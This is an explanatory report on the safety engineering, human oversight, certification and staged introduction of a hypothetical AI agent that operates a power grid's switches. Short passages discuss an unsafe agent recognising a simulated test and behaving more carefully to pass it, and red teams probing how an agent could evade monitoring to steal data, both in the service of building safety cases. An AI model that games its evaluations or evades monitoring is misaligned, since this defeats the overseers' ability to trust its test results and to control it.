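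On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, as Lawfare recounts in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). Anthropic restored them on 1 July. If the switching agent had used one of them, it would have been unavailable for about 520 commands over those 19 days, and a second data centre or internet link would not have helped.

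A second supplier could help, but an agent built on a different model would make its own errors, so the operator would have to keep both agents tested and approved even though it normally used only one. Dependence on one supplier may be a bigger problem for superintelligent agents, because governments have more reason to restrict the most capable models and fewer companies can supply a substitute.

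### Running the model on site

An operator can avoid some of these failures by running a model on its own computers. This requires the model's parameters, so the operator usually has to choose an open model, which anyone can download.

| Event | Model on a supplier's service | Model on the operator's computers |
|---|---|---|
| The supplier has an outage | The agent stops | The agent keeps running |
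| Outside communications fail | The agent stops | The agent keeps running with local data |
| The supplier retires the version | The operator must change models | The operator can keep the old version |
| A government orders a withdrawal | The agent stops | The operator still has the model, but may not be allowed to use it |
| The operator's computers fail | The agent may still run, but may be unable to reach the network | The agent stops unless there are spare computers |
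| Somebody finds a security flaw | The supplier repairs its service | The operator's staff must install the repair |

Three of the 20 interviewed teams used open models, either to avoid high running costs or to comply with rules against sharing sensitive data. One adapted a model for infrastructure maintenance and ran it on processors the company already owned. The other teams tended to choose the strongest model they could get, and said its cost was small compared with that of the experts whose time it saved.

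An open model with a trillion parameters, such as Kimi K2, needs about a terabyte of memory just to hold its parameters at one byte each. A large utility could afford the computers, but it would also need people to maintain them. Capability may be the harder limit. If only closed models can outperform the best dispatchers, an operator that insists on an open model won't have a superintelligent agent. It could run a closed model on site only if the developer agreed to install it there.

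Whichever it chooses, the operator should keep the guard and the fallback on site, so that an outage removes the agent's help but not the protection. The operator may have to work without the agent for a long time. iTnews (2026) reported in July that ASD had told operators of critical infrastructure to be ready to isolate their systems for three months. An operator that cut all its outside connections for that long would lose any agent that runs on a supplier's service, and its dispatchers would have to issue about 2,500 commands themselves.

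## Keeping human operators able to supervise and take over

Dispatchers who had to run a network for three months without its AI agent would need skills they rarely use while the agent does the work. Even on an ordinary day, somebody has to watch the agent and step in when it goes wrong. That person must notice the problem, understand it, decide what to do, and act in time to help. The table uses the hypothetical switching agent to show how each task gets harder when the agent is fast and knows more than its supervisor.

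| Supervisor's task | What the agent takes away | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Regular errors that keep people alert | One command in 10,000 is dangerous |
| Understand | The knowledge that comes from running the network by hand | The dispatcher doesn't know why the agent has opened three lines |
| Decide in time | Time to think | The agent has issued half its commands before the dispatcher has read the plan |
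| Act with effect | Practice, and a network that a person can manage | The dispatcher stops the agent halfway through a plan that nobody else can finish |

### Bainbridge's ironies

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) described most of these problems in process plants and cockpits. Designers often automate because they consider people unreliable, then leave operators the tasks that the designers could not work out how to automate. Operators get little practice, yet they must take over when the process is behaving abnormally and needs more skill than usual. Bainbridge feared that early automated plants were relying on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations would not have. The first dispatchers to supervise a switching agent would also have learned by switching lines themselves, but their successors would not.

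Bainbridge cited research showing that even highly motivated people cannot pay effective attention for more than about half an hour to a display where little happens. Making them keep a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. An alarm can replace constant watching, but someone still has to notice when the alarm fails.

The most serious irony Bainbridge describes is that if engineers install a computer because human judgement is inadequate for the job, the operator has no sound basis for deciding which of the computer's decisions to accept. She called this "an impossible task". If operators must check the details, she argued, the computer has to work by methods and at a speed they can follow, even when other methods would be more efficient.

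To take over, an operator also needs an up-to-date picture of the process. Manual operators sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get one. A dispatcher on the example network would have only six minutes after a late agent lost control of an overloaded line, so a simple program has to take over instead. Bainbridge likewise argued that the response must be automatic where failures develop within seconds, and that nobody should build a process if no reliable automatic response exists and the consequences of failure are unacceptable.

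She suggested letting operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift, or practise on a simulator. If the example network reserved one command in ten for its 20 dispatchers, each would issue about 50 a year, or one a week. That may preserve routine skills but gives little practice with storms. The most successful automated systems may need the most operator training, because operators rarely have to intervene.

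### Slower takeovers and misplaced trust

In *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*, Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2025) tested how 204 students took over from automation in simulated air traffic control. For half the students, the automation resolved conflicts between aircraft by itself, while for the rest it only highlighted aircraft at the same height on converging paths and the students decided whether to act. Both versions missed the same six of 30 conflicts, and students with the more automated version took longer to resolve them.

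Students resolved more of the conflicts that the automation missed when they trusted it more than they usually did, and fewer when they were tired or overloaded. The automation failed one time in five, which probably kept them more alert than an agent that fails once a year would.

A time limit based on the average takeover time is too short for the minority of drivers who need much longer. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, a review of 100 articles by Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026), cites an analysis in which drivers took 2.72 seconds on average to resume control of an automated car, but the averages in individual studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Takeover time is also measured only up to the driver's first deliberate movement of the wheel or brake, which may come before the driver fully understands the situation.

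A supervisor who has enough time may still defer to the machine because of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on automated output and discount evidence against it. People follow wrong advice and overlook problems that the machine did not flag.

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 dermatology physicians each answered 16 questions. They then saw the answer and citations given by CORA, an assistant built on a language model, and could change their own answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 percent. But when CORA was wrong and a physician had first answered correctly, the physician kept that answer in 23 of 25 cases where no citation seemed to support CORA, and in only 8 of 23 where one did. These numbers are small, and the team did not assign convincing citations at random, so some of the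 difference may come from harder questions. Still, the result suggests that an agent's errors could be harder to catch if it is good at justifying its plans.

Pathologists face a similar problem on a smaller scale. In the *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) experiment, they made 560 assessments with AI advice and switched to the AI's side of a diagnostic threshold in 67. They went from right to wrong in 38 and from wrong to right in 29. Time pressure did not make harmful switches more frequent, but it appeared to make the resulting errors larger.

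Experience only partly protects people from being misled by wrong automated advice. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was an AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7 to 19.8 percent among inexperienced readers and from 82.3 to 45.5 percent among very experienced ones.

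The effect may be weaker in everyday work. In the clinical trial reported in *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, researchers could not distinguish the notes of physicians who had a chatbot's help from those of physicians who did not. But notes reflect physicians' decisions only indirectly, and the trial does not report how often physicians caught the chatbot's errors.

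### How many reviewers an agent needs

Suppose another invented agent issues a command every two seconds, and a reviewer needs 30 seconds to check one. To check them all, the operator needs:

30 seconds per review ÷ 2 seconds per command = 15 reviewers

Even 15 reviewers are too few in practice, because they would never be idle and any slow review would start a queue. Covering one post around the clock takes about five people, so 15 posts need about 75 staff. A single reviewer could check only one command in 15. If that reviewer recognised 80 percent of the dangerous commands they saw, they would catch about 5 percent of all dangerous commands.

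The switching agent is much slower. Reviewing its 10,000 commands a year would take 83 hours, which any operator could manage. During a storm, though, checking a 40-command plan one command at a time would take 20 minutes, far more than the nine minutes available to relieve an overloaded line. On calm days, the difficulty is staying alert through 9,999 safe commands to catch the dangerous one.

### Approving commands or stopping the agent

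| Arrangement | When it makes sense | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A person approves every action | Actions are few and can wait, and the reviewer can judge them | Reviewers start to approve out of habit |
| A person approves selected actions | A few recognisable actions carry most of the danger | Dangerous actions outside the selection go unreviewed |
| A person watches and can halt the agent | Actions are too frequent to approve, harm develops slowly, and stopping is safe | Halting cannot undo an action that does harm at once |

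The second arrangement suits the switching agent's main hazard. The agent issues 1,000 commands a year to reconnect a line after repair work, or about three a day, so a dispatcher can spend ten minutes on each and phone the crew instead of relying on the permit register.

According to research summarised in *Trusting the Tool* (2026), making people decide before they see a machine's recommendation helps reduce overreliance. Explanations also help when checking an answer is easier than solving the problem, but otherwise they can increase overreliance. The agent should therefore provide evidence that is quick to check, such as a list of the lines that will be live. Deciding first is only a partial remedy, since the physicians who used CORA had all recorded their own answers before they saw its advice.

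A halt button is a weak protection against fast agents. If a supervisor needs 30 seconds to notice a problem and press the button, an agent that acts every two seconds will have issued 15 more commands. The button works better for a long storm plan, provided that stopping at any step leaves the network safe.

The supervisor may also be called too late. In *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, the software reliability writer Lorin Hochstein (2026) predicts incidents in which an agent tries to repair a fault, makes it worse, and calls a person only after several failed attempts. That person would then have to understand both the original fault and everything the agent did, perhaps while the agent is still acting. Operators can prepare for this with little effort by limiting the number of repairs an agent may attempt before it calls someone, and by making sure the halt button cuts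 off the agent's access to the equipment.

### When the override is usually the worse choice

Suppose the switching agent issues 10,000 commands a year, one of which is dangerous, and a dispatcher judges 99 percent of them correctly. The dispatcher would probably stop the dangerous command but would also block about 100 safe ones, so about 99 percent of the overrides would be mistakes. If each mistaken block delayed work by ten minutes, the delays would total about 17 hours a year, which would be worth accepting to prevent a death. But if the blocked commands were restoring power to a hospital, the delays could cause more deaths than the override prevented.

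Medical trials show that people can lower the performance of a good AI system. By Chanda and colleagues' counts, CORA would have scored about 87.5 percent on its own, while the physicians it advised scored 82.6 percent. In 219 cases, only one of them, CORA or the physician, was right at first, and in 171 of those it was CORA. The physicians then rejected CORA's correct advice 61 times and its wrong advice 31 times.

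*Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians diagnosed written cases. Those with a language model scored 76 percent and those without one scored 74 percent, but the model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises two trials, from 2025 and 2026, in which AI improved physicians' performance, but physicians with AI did not clearly do better than AI alone.

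These results weaken the common assumption that a person and an AI system together must be better than either alone. But a supervisor who is worse on average can still catch errors that the agent misses, including gross ones. CORA gave 92 wrong answers, and the physician had initially been right on 48 of them. On the flight before the Lion Air 737 MAX crashed, the crew saved the aircraft by switching off its electric trim. People also often have information that the machine lacks, as *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) notes of air traffic controllers. And a person is less likely than a second language model to share the agent's mistakes, unless the person relies on the same faulty data.

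Accountability is another reason to keep the override, because people harmed by a decision can demand an explanation from someone who had the authority to refuse it. This argument holds only if that person had enough time and information to refuse. A reviewer who must approve a command every two seconds would take the blame without real control.

An override is easiest to justify when it lets people refuse the agent's command but not freely substitute their own. If a dispatcher refuses a command, the network stays as it is or moves to a prepared safe state, and anything the dispatcher orders instead has to pass the same guard as the agent's commands. A dispatcher who has just heard from a crew that it is still working on the line should be able to stop the agent immediately. A dispatcher who just finds a storm plan strange is more likely to be wrong, especially if the agent is superintelligent,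 and should simulate the plan or ask a colleague first if there is time.

### What laws and governments ask for

*Article 14* of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people assigned to oversee a system must be able to understand its abilities and limits, monitor it, interpret its output, override it, and stop it in a safe state. The developer must also enable them to stay aware of automation bias.

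These duties correspond closely to noticing, understanding, deciding and acting, but the article sets no response time or rate at which supervisors must catch errors. It sets no staffing level either, except that two people must normally confirm an identification made by a remote biometric system before anyone acts on it. Otherwise, it requires measures "commensurate with the risks" and leaves others to set the figures. The requirement that supervisors be aware of automation bias is also weak, because a supervisor who knows about the bias may still fail to resist it.

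Recent political statements are even less specific. *We need to draw a line in the sand*, from the UK Prime Minister's Office (30 November 2026), called for international agreement that AI does what people want and that "we can tell when it is going wrong and step in". The UK's AI Security Institute is to publish details of proposed standards before the next G20 meeting.

Presidents Trump and Xi discussed military AI in Shenzhen that month. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said both sides agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). He did not define "major" or "involved", and Udinmwen (2026) reported in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government had explained how the agreement would work. The word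 "involved" covers both an officer who approves a list of targets in two seconds and one who studies each target for an hour.

Engineers need a testable requirement. For the switching agent, it might be that the dispatcher on duty halts the agent within two minutes of a specified fault, with no more than one miss in 20. By the rule of three, showing this with 95 percent confidence takes 60 drills without a miss. The drills belong on a simulator, because Bainbridge warned that operators would stop trusting a live system if someone faked its failures. If each of the 20 dispatchers did one drill a month, 60 drills would take three months. A full year without a miss would support a claim of about one miss in 80, but the real miss rate is probably higher, because people expect trouble in a drill. At that rate of drilling, showing that the dispatchers match the guard's assumed rate of one miss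 in 1,000 would take more than 12 years.

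## Making the safety case and getting approval

Drills with dispatchers, tests of the agent and a proof about its guard each cover part of the hypothetical switching agent's safety. Someone must then decide whether together they are enough to let the agent operate, and in many industries a safety case supports that decision. The standard definition, quoted in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), limits a safety case to one use in one setting. This limit is awkward for a general agent, which its developer may sell for thousands of applications.

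### A short safety case for the switching agent

Engineers start a safety case with a claim that names the harm, the conditions and the permitted rate, because "the agent is safe" is too vague to be proved wrong. They then break this claim into smaller ones until evidence, such as a proof, a test or an inspection, can directly support each one. A good case also states the doubts about each step of the argument.

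The example below covers only the agent's main hazard and uses the invented figures from earlier sections.

| Step | Claim | Evidence | Stated doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main claim | Within its envelope, the agent puts voltage on a line where people are working at most once in 1,000 years | Claims 1 to 4 | Other hazards, such as a blackout, need their own arguments |
| Claim 1 | The guard blocks any command that would make a line with an open permit live | A machine-checked proof | The network diagram may omit a source of power |
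| Claim 2 | Dispatchers close a permit while a crew is still working at most once in 10,000 jobs | Audited records from several networks | Nobody may notice an early closure that hurts no one |
| Claim 3 | A crew's mechanical lock is missing at most once in 100 jobs | Unannounced inspections | Inspectors may visit mostly in good weather |
| **Claim 4 (weakest link)** | A lock is no more likely to be missing when a permit has been closed early | An engineer's judgement | One misunderstanding could cause both mistakes |

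If all four claims hold, the locks bring the rate down to the target, as estimated earlier:

1,000 reconnections a year after repair work × 1/10,000 × 1/100 = 1 in 1,000 years

This calculation assumes that the agent always reconnects a line once its permit is closed, so it does not include the agent's own reliability. That makes the safety case much easier to defend than one that depends on the agent's judgement.

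Claim 4 is the weakest because no measurement supports it. Suppose two crews work on one line and the second relies on the first crew's lock. The first crew finishes, removes its lock and phones in, and the dispatcher closes the permit for both. One misunderstanding has removed both of the second crew's protections, the lock and the permit. If one early closure in 20 happened this way, the agent would put voltage on an occupied line about once in 170 years, six times the permitted rate.

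The operator can address this doubt by requiring every crew to fit its own lock and checking that it does. But the original calculation only just met the target, with no allowance for a power source missing from the diagram, so at least one of the other figures must also improve.

### How Assurance 2.0 looks for flaws

Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, who want engineers to treat AI models as untrusted components, were among the first to propose structured safety cases. They later saw them "floundering" when people applied them to machine learning, so they proposed a stricter method in *Assurance 2.0* (2020).

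*Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) allows only five kinds of step in an argument. Engineers can make a vague claim precise, split a claim into parts, replace a claim with another that implies it, calculate a result, or attach evidence. The smaller claims must normally guarantee the larger one. Without claim 4, the switching agent's case would not have met this requirement, because the multiplication is valid only if missing locks and early closures are independent. Claim 4 states that assumption explicitly so that reviewers can challenge it.

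Reviewers challenge the argument with defeaters, which are specific reasons why a claim, a step or a piece of evidence might be wrong. For example, the two crews share a lock, which is a defeater for claim 4. Engineers must refute each defeater, change the system so it no longer applies, or accept it openly as a remaining risk. Refuted defeaters stay on file so later reviewers can see whether someone has already considered their doubts. Bloomfield and Rushby accept a finished argument only if nobody can think of new information that would change the conclusion.

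Reviewers also separate what a test measured from what people want to infer from it. A test might find that none of the agent's 30 million commands in simulation was dangerous. People want to infer that the agent will almost never issue a dangerous command in service. To judge how well the result supports that inference, reviewers can compare how likely the result would be if the inference were true with how likely it would be if the inference were false.

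Suppose a safe agent has a 90 percent chance of passing the simulated test and an unsafe one has a 5 percent chance. A pass is 18 times as likely from a safe agent, so a reviewer who started at even odds should become about 95 percent confident that the agent is safe. If an unsafe agent could recognise the simulation and behave more carefully, its chance of passing might be 60 percent. A pass would then raise the reviewer's confidence only to 60 percent.

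Putting one probability on a whole safety case is more controversial. According to *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), a review by Graydon and Holloway found that proposed techniques for this sometimes gave implausible results. Bloomfield and Rushby expect their method to avoid this problem, because they assign probabilities only after reviewers have judged the argument sound, and they estimate conservatively. But they concede that the resulting figures for high-level claims mean little in absolute terms and should be used only for comparison. A regulator told that a case is "95 percent certain" should not treat that figure like a measured failure rate.

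### The Nimrod and the problem of confirmation bias

On 2 September 2006, a British Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan soon after mid-air refuelling, and all 14 people on board died. Leaked or overflowing fuel had probably reached a very hot air duct. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had recently prepared a safety case for the Nimrod that was meant to find such hazards.

Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official inquiry, concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that the safety case was "a lamentable job from start to finish". Many people involved assumed the aircraft was safe anyway because it had flown for about 30 years, so they treated the case as paperwork. BAE left many hazards unresolved. Haddon-Cave also criticised the defence ministry's team and its independent adviser, QinetiQ, for accepting the work.

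Nancy Leveson, who developed the STPA hazard analysis method, has argued that safety cases encourage confirmation bias. People who have to argue that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is and discount the rest. She recommends that they try to show that the system is unsafe.

Defenders of safety cases reply that the Nimrod team did the job badly, and that a good case would have identified the hazard from the duct. Haddon-Cave himself wanted to keep safety cases, but he wanted them shorter and written by people who know the aircraft, and he proposed calling them "risk cases". Approval by checklist can also fail, since the 737 MAX's MCAS software met all its certification requirements.

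Bloomfield and Rushby accept much of Leveson's criticism. They name complacency and confirmation bias as the main hazards, and they recommend counter-cases, which argue that the system is unsafe. Counter-cases are the better reply to her criticism because they change what reviewers have to do. They can still fail if the people making a case write weak objections and then refute them, so the objectors need independence, time and the authority to delay approval. There is little direct evidence that defeaters prevent mistakes like those in the Nimrod case.

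A superintelligent agent could worsen the bias by writing a very persuasive case for itself. The physicians had this problem on a smaller scale, accepting wrong advice more often when its citations looked convincing. The operator would do better to have the agent write the counter-case, because people can check an objection such as the shared lock with one phone call to a crew. Software can also look for some logical faults. *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024) describes a method for automatically analysing the meaning of a case's claims.

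### Why DO-178C does not suit trained networks

Many regulators prescribe how developers must build and test software, rather than relying on a free-form argument alone. In aviation, the main standard is DO-178C, under which developers trace every requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that check it. They also trace the code back to the requirements to make sure that all of it has a purpose, and measure how much of it their tests exercise.

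This approach would suit the switching agent's guard. One statement in its code might block a command if the line would become live and its permit is open. For the most critical software, testers must show that each of the two conditions can change the result by itself. Three tests are enough: one where the line would become live and the permit is open, one where the line would become live and the permit is closed, and one where the line would not become live and the permit is open.

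A trained neural network's behaviour comes from the combined effect of all its parameters, so no line of code implements a rule such as "do not reconnect an occupied line". Few of the parameters have a meaning that a reviewer could state. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer point out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that every input exercises all the neurons to some degree. A single test can therefore reach 100 percent coverage while giving almost no evidence of how the network behaves on other inputs.

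Aviation's proposed replacement, "learning assurance", moves much of the checking from code to data. Developers describe the conditions in which the system will operate, show that the training and test data represent them, and estimate how well the network will handle new inputs. They must also show that the network behaves the same on the aircraft's computer as it did in training.

This suits a small neural network with one function much better than a language-model agent. The operator of the switching agent would need the developer's records of a vast training set that nobody collected with power networks in mind. Much of the agent's skill may come from reinforcement learning, but the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) initially accepts only supervised learning, in which people give the network examples with correct answers. The FAA is concerned that the draft standard concentrates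 on how developers build a model and pays too little attention to how the finished model performs.

### What each sector would approve

Aviation grades software by how much harm its failure could cause, from level A (catastrophic) to level E (no effect on safety). Other sectors use other scales or none, so the table gives only a rough comparison as of December 2026.

| Sector | Most critical use open to a learned system | Could an open-ended agent be approved? |
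|---|---|---|
| Aviation, EU | Level C at first | No |
| Aviation, US | Decided case by case, starting at level D | No established route |
| Road vehicles | Driving without a human driver | Only as a driving system with stated limits |
| Medical devices, US | Any risk class in principle | Only for each stated medical use |
| Nuclear power, US | Mainly advice and analysis | Not to operate reactor controls |
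| General industry | No agreed limit | No established route, though it could work behind a conventional safety system |

#### Aviation

EASA has the most detailed plans. It published its first proposed AI rules in November 2025. According to its summary, they set general requirements for trustworthy AI in response to the EU's AI Act. A second proposal is meant to connect these requirements to the rules for particular kinds of aviation. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported in September 2026 that this work was still under way.

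In June 2026, EASA also released a draft of its third concept paper, which is non-binding guidance. The draft covers "advanced automation", in which the human user may be remote or absent. Its scope includes language models, but *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm*, a June 2026 blog post about the draft, quotes its statement that artificial general intelligence "falls outside the boundaries of what can presently be certified".

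EASA will initially accept no learned components at levels A or B. It told Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* that it also bars systems that keep learning in service. Its draft would let a system that makes flying safer overall qualify at one level lower than usual, except where failure could be catastrophic. This matters for highly capable agents because certification has traditionally given no credit for the accidents a system prevents.

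The FAA prefers to learn from individual projects. Its first notable case was a small neural network from Collins Aerospace that recommends cruising altitudes to pilots. Collins and the FAA chose a level D function, where the pilot can ignore a bad recommendation, and agreed on what evidence would be acceptable. Cofer works for Collins, but Bezzecchi and colleagues say the network received no relief from the usual requirements.

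Both regulators are waiting for a joint standard, known as ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. In August 2025, SAE International (2025) expected to publish it in June 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still lists it as a draft, with a target of 31 December 2026, and gives June 2027 as the expected date for an analysis of reinforcement learning. The first edition will cover only levels C and D.

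Such limits protect people only if engineers grade the function correctly. Boeing rated an unwanted activation of MCAS as "major", which normally corresponds to level C, so a learned version of MCAS could have fallen within the new standard's scope. On aviation's scale, an error that kills a repair crew would be at least level B, which rules out using the switching agent on its own. Aviation practice sometimes lets engineers assign a lower level to one of two independent components, so adding a verified guard might bring the agent within the limit, though this again depends on the two failing independently.

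#### Roads, medicine, nuclear power and industry

Road vehicles are much further ahead in using learned systems where failure can kill. UL 4600, a US standard for autonomous products, requires a safety case and lists the topics the case must address, but sets no pass mark for driving. ISO/PAS 8800, which ELISA's *AI-based Tooling* (2026) lists among the newer AI safety standards, covers AI in road vehicles more generally. Neither document authorizes a vehicle to operate on public roads. US manufacturers certify their own vehicles against federal standards, and some states require permits for driverless operation. Driverless cars operate within stated limits, such as the mapped area of a city, so their approval does not set a precedent for an agent that can take on any task.

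The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has authorised more than 1,000 medical devices that use AI. It reviews each for an intended use, such as finding possible strokes on a scan. An agent able to do almost anything on a ward has no single intended use to review. Some software that advises clinicians is exempt from review, but one condition is that clinicians can independently examine the basis for the advice. A superintelligent agent would probably fail that condition if clinicians could not follow its reasoning, so greater capability could bring it under stricter rules.

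US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) rules have long let only licensed operators manipulate a nuclear reactor's controls. An agent can analyse inspection records or suggest a maintenance plan without breaking this rule, but it can't take the operator's place. The NRC has published a notional scale of AI autonomy that runs up to full autonomy, but the scale doesn't authorize any use of AI. A 2025 executive order told the commission to overhaul its regulations, so the rule on operators could change.

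IEC 61508, the general industrial standard, advises against using AI to correct faults in software at SIL 2 and above, and the switching agent's target falls in SIL 2. A 2024 technical report from ISO and IEC sorts AI technology into three classes. Existing safety standards can handle the first, additional methods can make up for the gaps in the second, and no known set of methods is sufficient for the third. A large language model probably belongs in the third class when it performs a safety function itself. The report's planned successor, ISO/IEC 22440, was still a draft in June 2026, according to ELISA.

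The most practical approach is therefore to claim no safety credit for the switching agent. The operator would assign the safety function to the guard and locks, which engineers can assess with conventional methods, and treat the agent as a source of possibly dangerous requests. This approach addresses the danger to repair crews but not the quality of storm plans.

### The EU AI Act's later dates

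The AI Act adds duties across sectors for "high-risk" systems, including risk management, record-keeping and human oversight. A 2026 amendment postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists directly, such as safety components in electricity supply, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates. If the switching agent counts as a safety component, the earlier date applies, and its developer could generally assess its compliance without an outside body.

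The amendment, the European Union's *Regulation 2026/1744* (2026), also allows some of the Act's duties to be limited where a product law already gives equal or better protection. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to adopt the detailed measures, so developers may not know which duties apply to some products until a year before those duties take effect.

### Safety cases for frontier models

AI developers and government institutes have started drafting safety cases for frontier models, the most capable general models. In *Safety Cases* (2024), Clymer and colleagues sort the possible arguments into four kinds. A developer can argue that a model cannot cause a catastrophe, that outside controls would stop it, that it would behave well even if it could cause one, or that trustworthy AI advisers judge it safe.

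Inability arguments apply most broadly, because they hold for almost any customer if the tests are good enough. In 2024, researchers including staff of the UK AI Security Institute drafted a template for arguing that a model lacks the skill to help people carry out serious cyberattacks. Such an argument fails once models gain the skill, and in December 2026 the institute found in its own tests that some models could break into its hardest simulated network.

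Control arguments are closer to ordinary safety engineering because they depend on a particular setting. In *A sketch of an AI control safety case* (2025), Korbak and colleagues considered a hypothetical agent that works inside an AI company and might try to steal data. A red team would look for ways the agent could get past the company's monitoring. The argument would not transfer to a customer with different tools and monitoring.

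Bloomfield and Rushby criticise the wider safety plans of governments and AI companies for leaving out this context. The plans they examined in 2024 relied on weak evidence, such as attempts to provoke bad behaviour, and on adjusting the model, which they compare to a "fox guarding the henhouse". They note that the FAA certifies aircraft, engines and propellers, but never software by itself. They accept that the developer of a general-purpose model can't know every use, and suggest working through representative ones.

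Developers can reasonably reply that no hospital or grid operator can test whether a model could help build a weapon or escape control. Developers' safety cases address harms that can arise whoever the customer is. A network operator could also use a developer's case as evidence for one claim in its own, such as that the agent is unlikely to try to bypass the guard. The operator would need enough access to the developer's tests to judge whether that claim applied to the version it had bought. The developer's case would not cover early permit closures or missing locks.

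## Introducing, monitoring and updating the agent

A safety case contains estimates that people can check only in real operation, such as how often dispatchers close a permit too early. The operator of the hypothetical switching agent can therefore give it authority in stages, and withdraw authority if the estimates prove wrong.

### Four stages of authority

The table shows one way to do this. Its thresholds are invented, except for the 30,000 safe commands the agent needs, a figure that comes from the earlier division of the target between agent and guard.

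| Stage | Evidence that opens it | Sign that closes it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent proposes commands that nobody carries out | It has passed its simulator tests | It tries to reach equipment outside its approved list |
| The agent advises, and dispatchers decide | 30,000 proposals without a dangerous one | Dispatchers approve its advice without checking it |
| The agent operates 5 substations in calm weather | A year of good advice, including storms, and successful takeover drills | The guard blocks a dangerous command that engineers cannot explain |
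| The agent operates all 40 substations | A year at 5 substations without an unexplained block | The guard blocks four dangerous commands in a year, or the model changes |

Engineers often call the first stage shadow running. It exposes the agent to real weather, messages and register errors while dispatchers still run the network. Ten networks doing this together would collect 30,000 proposals in less than four months. The guard can screen them for danger to crews, but people have to judge their quality, because a proposal that differs from the dispatcher's may be better.

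Shadow running tests single decisions better than long plans. The network responds only to the dispatcher's commands, so after the first disagreement the agent has to plan from a different network state than the one its own commands would have produced. The agent may also notice that its commands have no effect.

Operators will find it easier to close a stage if they agree beforehand on the rule for doing so. Under the division of the target, the agent may issue about one dangerous command a year, which the guard should block. At that rate, the probability of four or more in a year is only about 2 percent, so a fourth within a year is good evidence that the agent is worse than the operator assumed.

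### Waymo's record on city streets

Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, is the best-documented case of a staged introduction. The project began at Google in 2009 and opened a driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020. It expanded to San Francisco in 2022, Los Angeles in 2023 and, on a limited scale, Austin in 2024, according to *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body funded by insurers. Waymo enters new areas in steps that include closed-course trials and phased testing on public roads, as Paoletto (2026) reports in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*.

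Waymo's driverless mileage has grown very quickly. Waymo (2023) counted two police-reportable collisions in its first million miles without a human driver. Total mileage reached 7.14 million by October 2023, according to a company study by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, and about 50 million by the end of 2024. By June 2026 it was 271.3 million and growing by more than 4 million a week, according to CleanTechnica's *Waymo Shares Stunning Safety Update* (2026).

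Waymo publishes its own comparison with human drivers. It uses police-reported crashes from the same counties, excludes freeways, and gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most. For injury crashes, it also adds an estimate of unreported ones.

*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), an IIHS study, addressed the reporting problem by filtering the companies' crash reports instead. Until June 2025, companies had to report even trivial contacts to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, so the researchers read the description of each incident and judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police. Of 736 crashes across all companies, 22 percent met or might have met this standard. The researchers compared the 64 of these that involved driverless Waymos with human crashes in the same urban areas, also excluding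 freeways.

| Study | Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo, to June 2026 | Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95 percent lower |
| Waymo, to June 2026 | Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82 percent lower |
| Waymo, to June 2026 | Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82 percent lower |
| Teoh and colleagues, 2021 to 2024 | Any police-reportable crash | 1.28 | 4.06 | 68 percent lower |
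| Teoh and colleagues, 2021 to 2024 | Any injury | 0.28 | 1.49 | 81 percent lower |

The two studies agree closely on injuries, even though Waymo's figure for human drivers is 2.5 times as high as IIHS's. The figures for single cities are less certain. Waymo estimates that human drivers in San Francisco have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, and that its own rate is 90 percent lower. Teoh and colleagues put the human rate there at 1.27, and found that Waymo had 35 percent fewer police-reportable crashes of all kinds in the city. In Austin, Waymo's rate was 3 percent higher than the human one, but that rate is based on two crashes.

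IIHS is not fully independent of Waymo, since Waymo presents IIHS's head of research as one of its safety research partners and IIHS relied on Waymo's mileage figures. Teoh and colleagues still made several criticisms. The human average includes drunk and distracted drivers, so beating it does not make a car "safe". Nearly half of the Waymos in the 64 crashes were empty, so there were fewer people to injure. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) estimated that empty vehicles explain about 42 percent of the gap between driverless and human-driven cars in how often a crash injures someone. Waymo reasonably replies that its airbag results do not depend on passengers and show a similar improvement.

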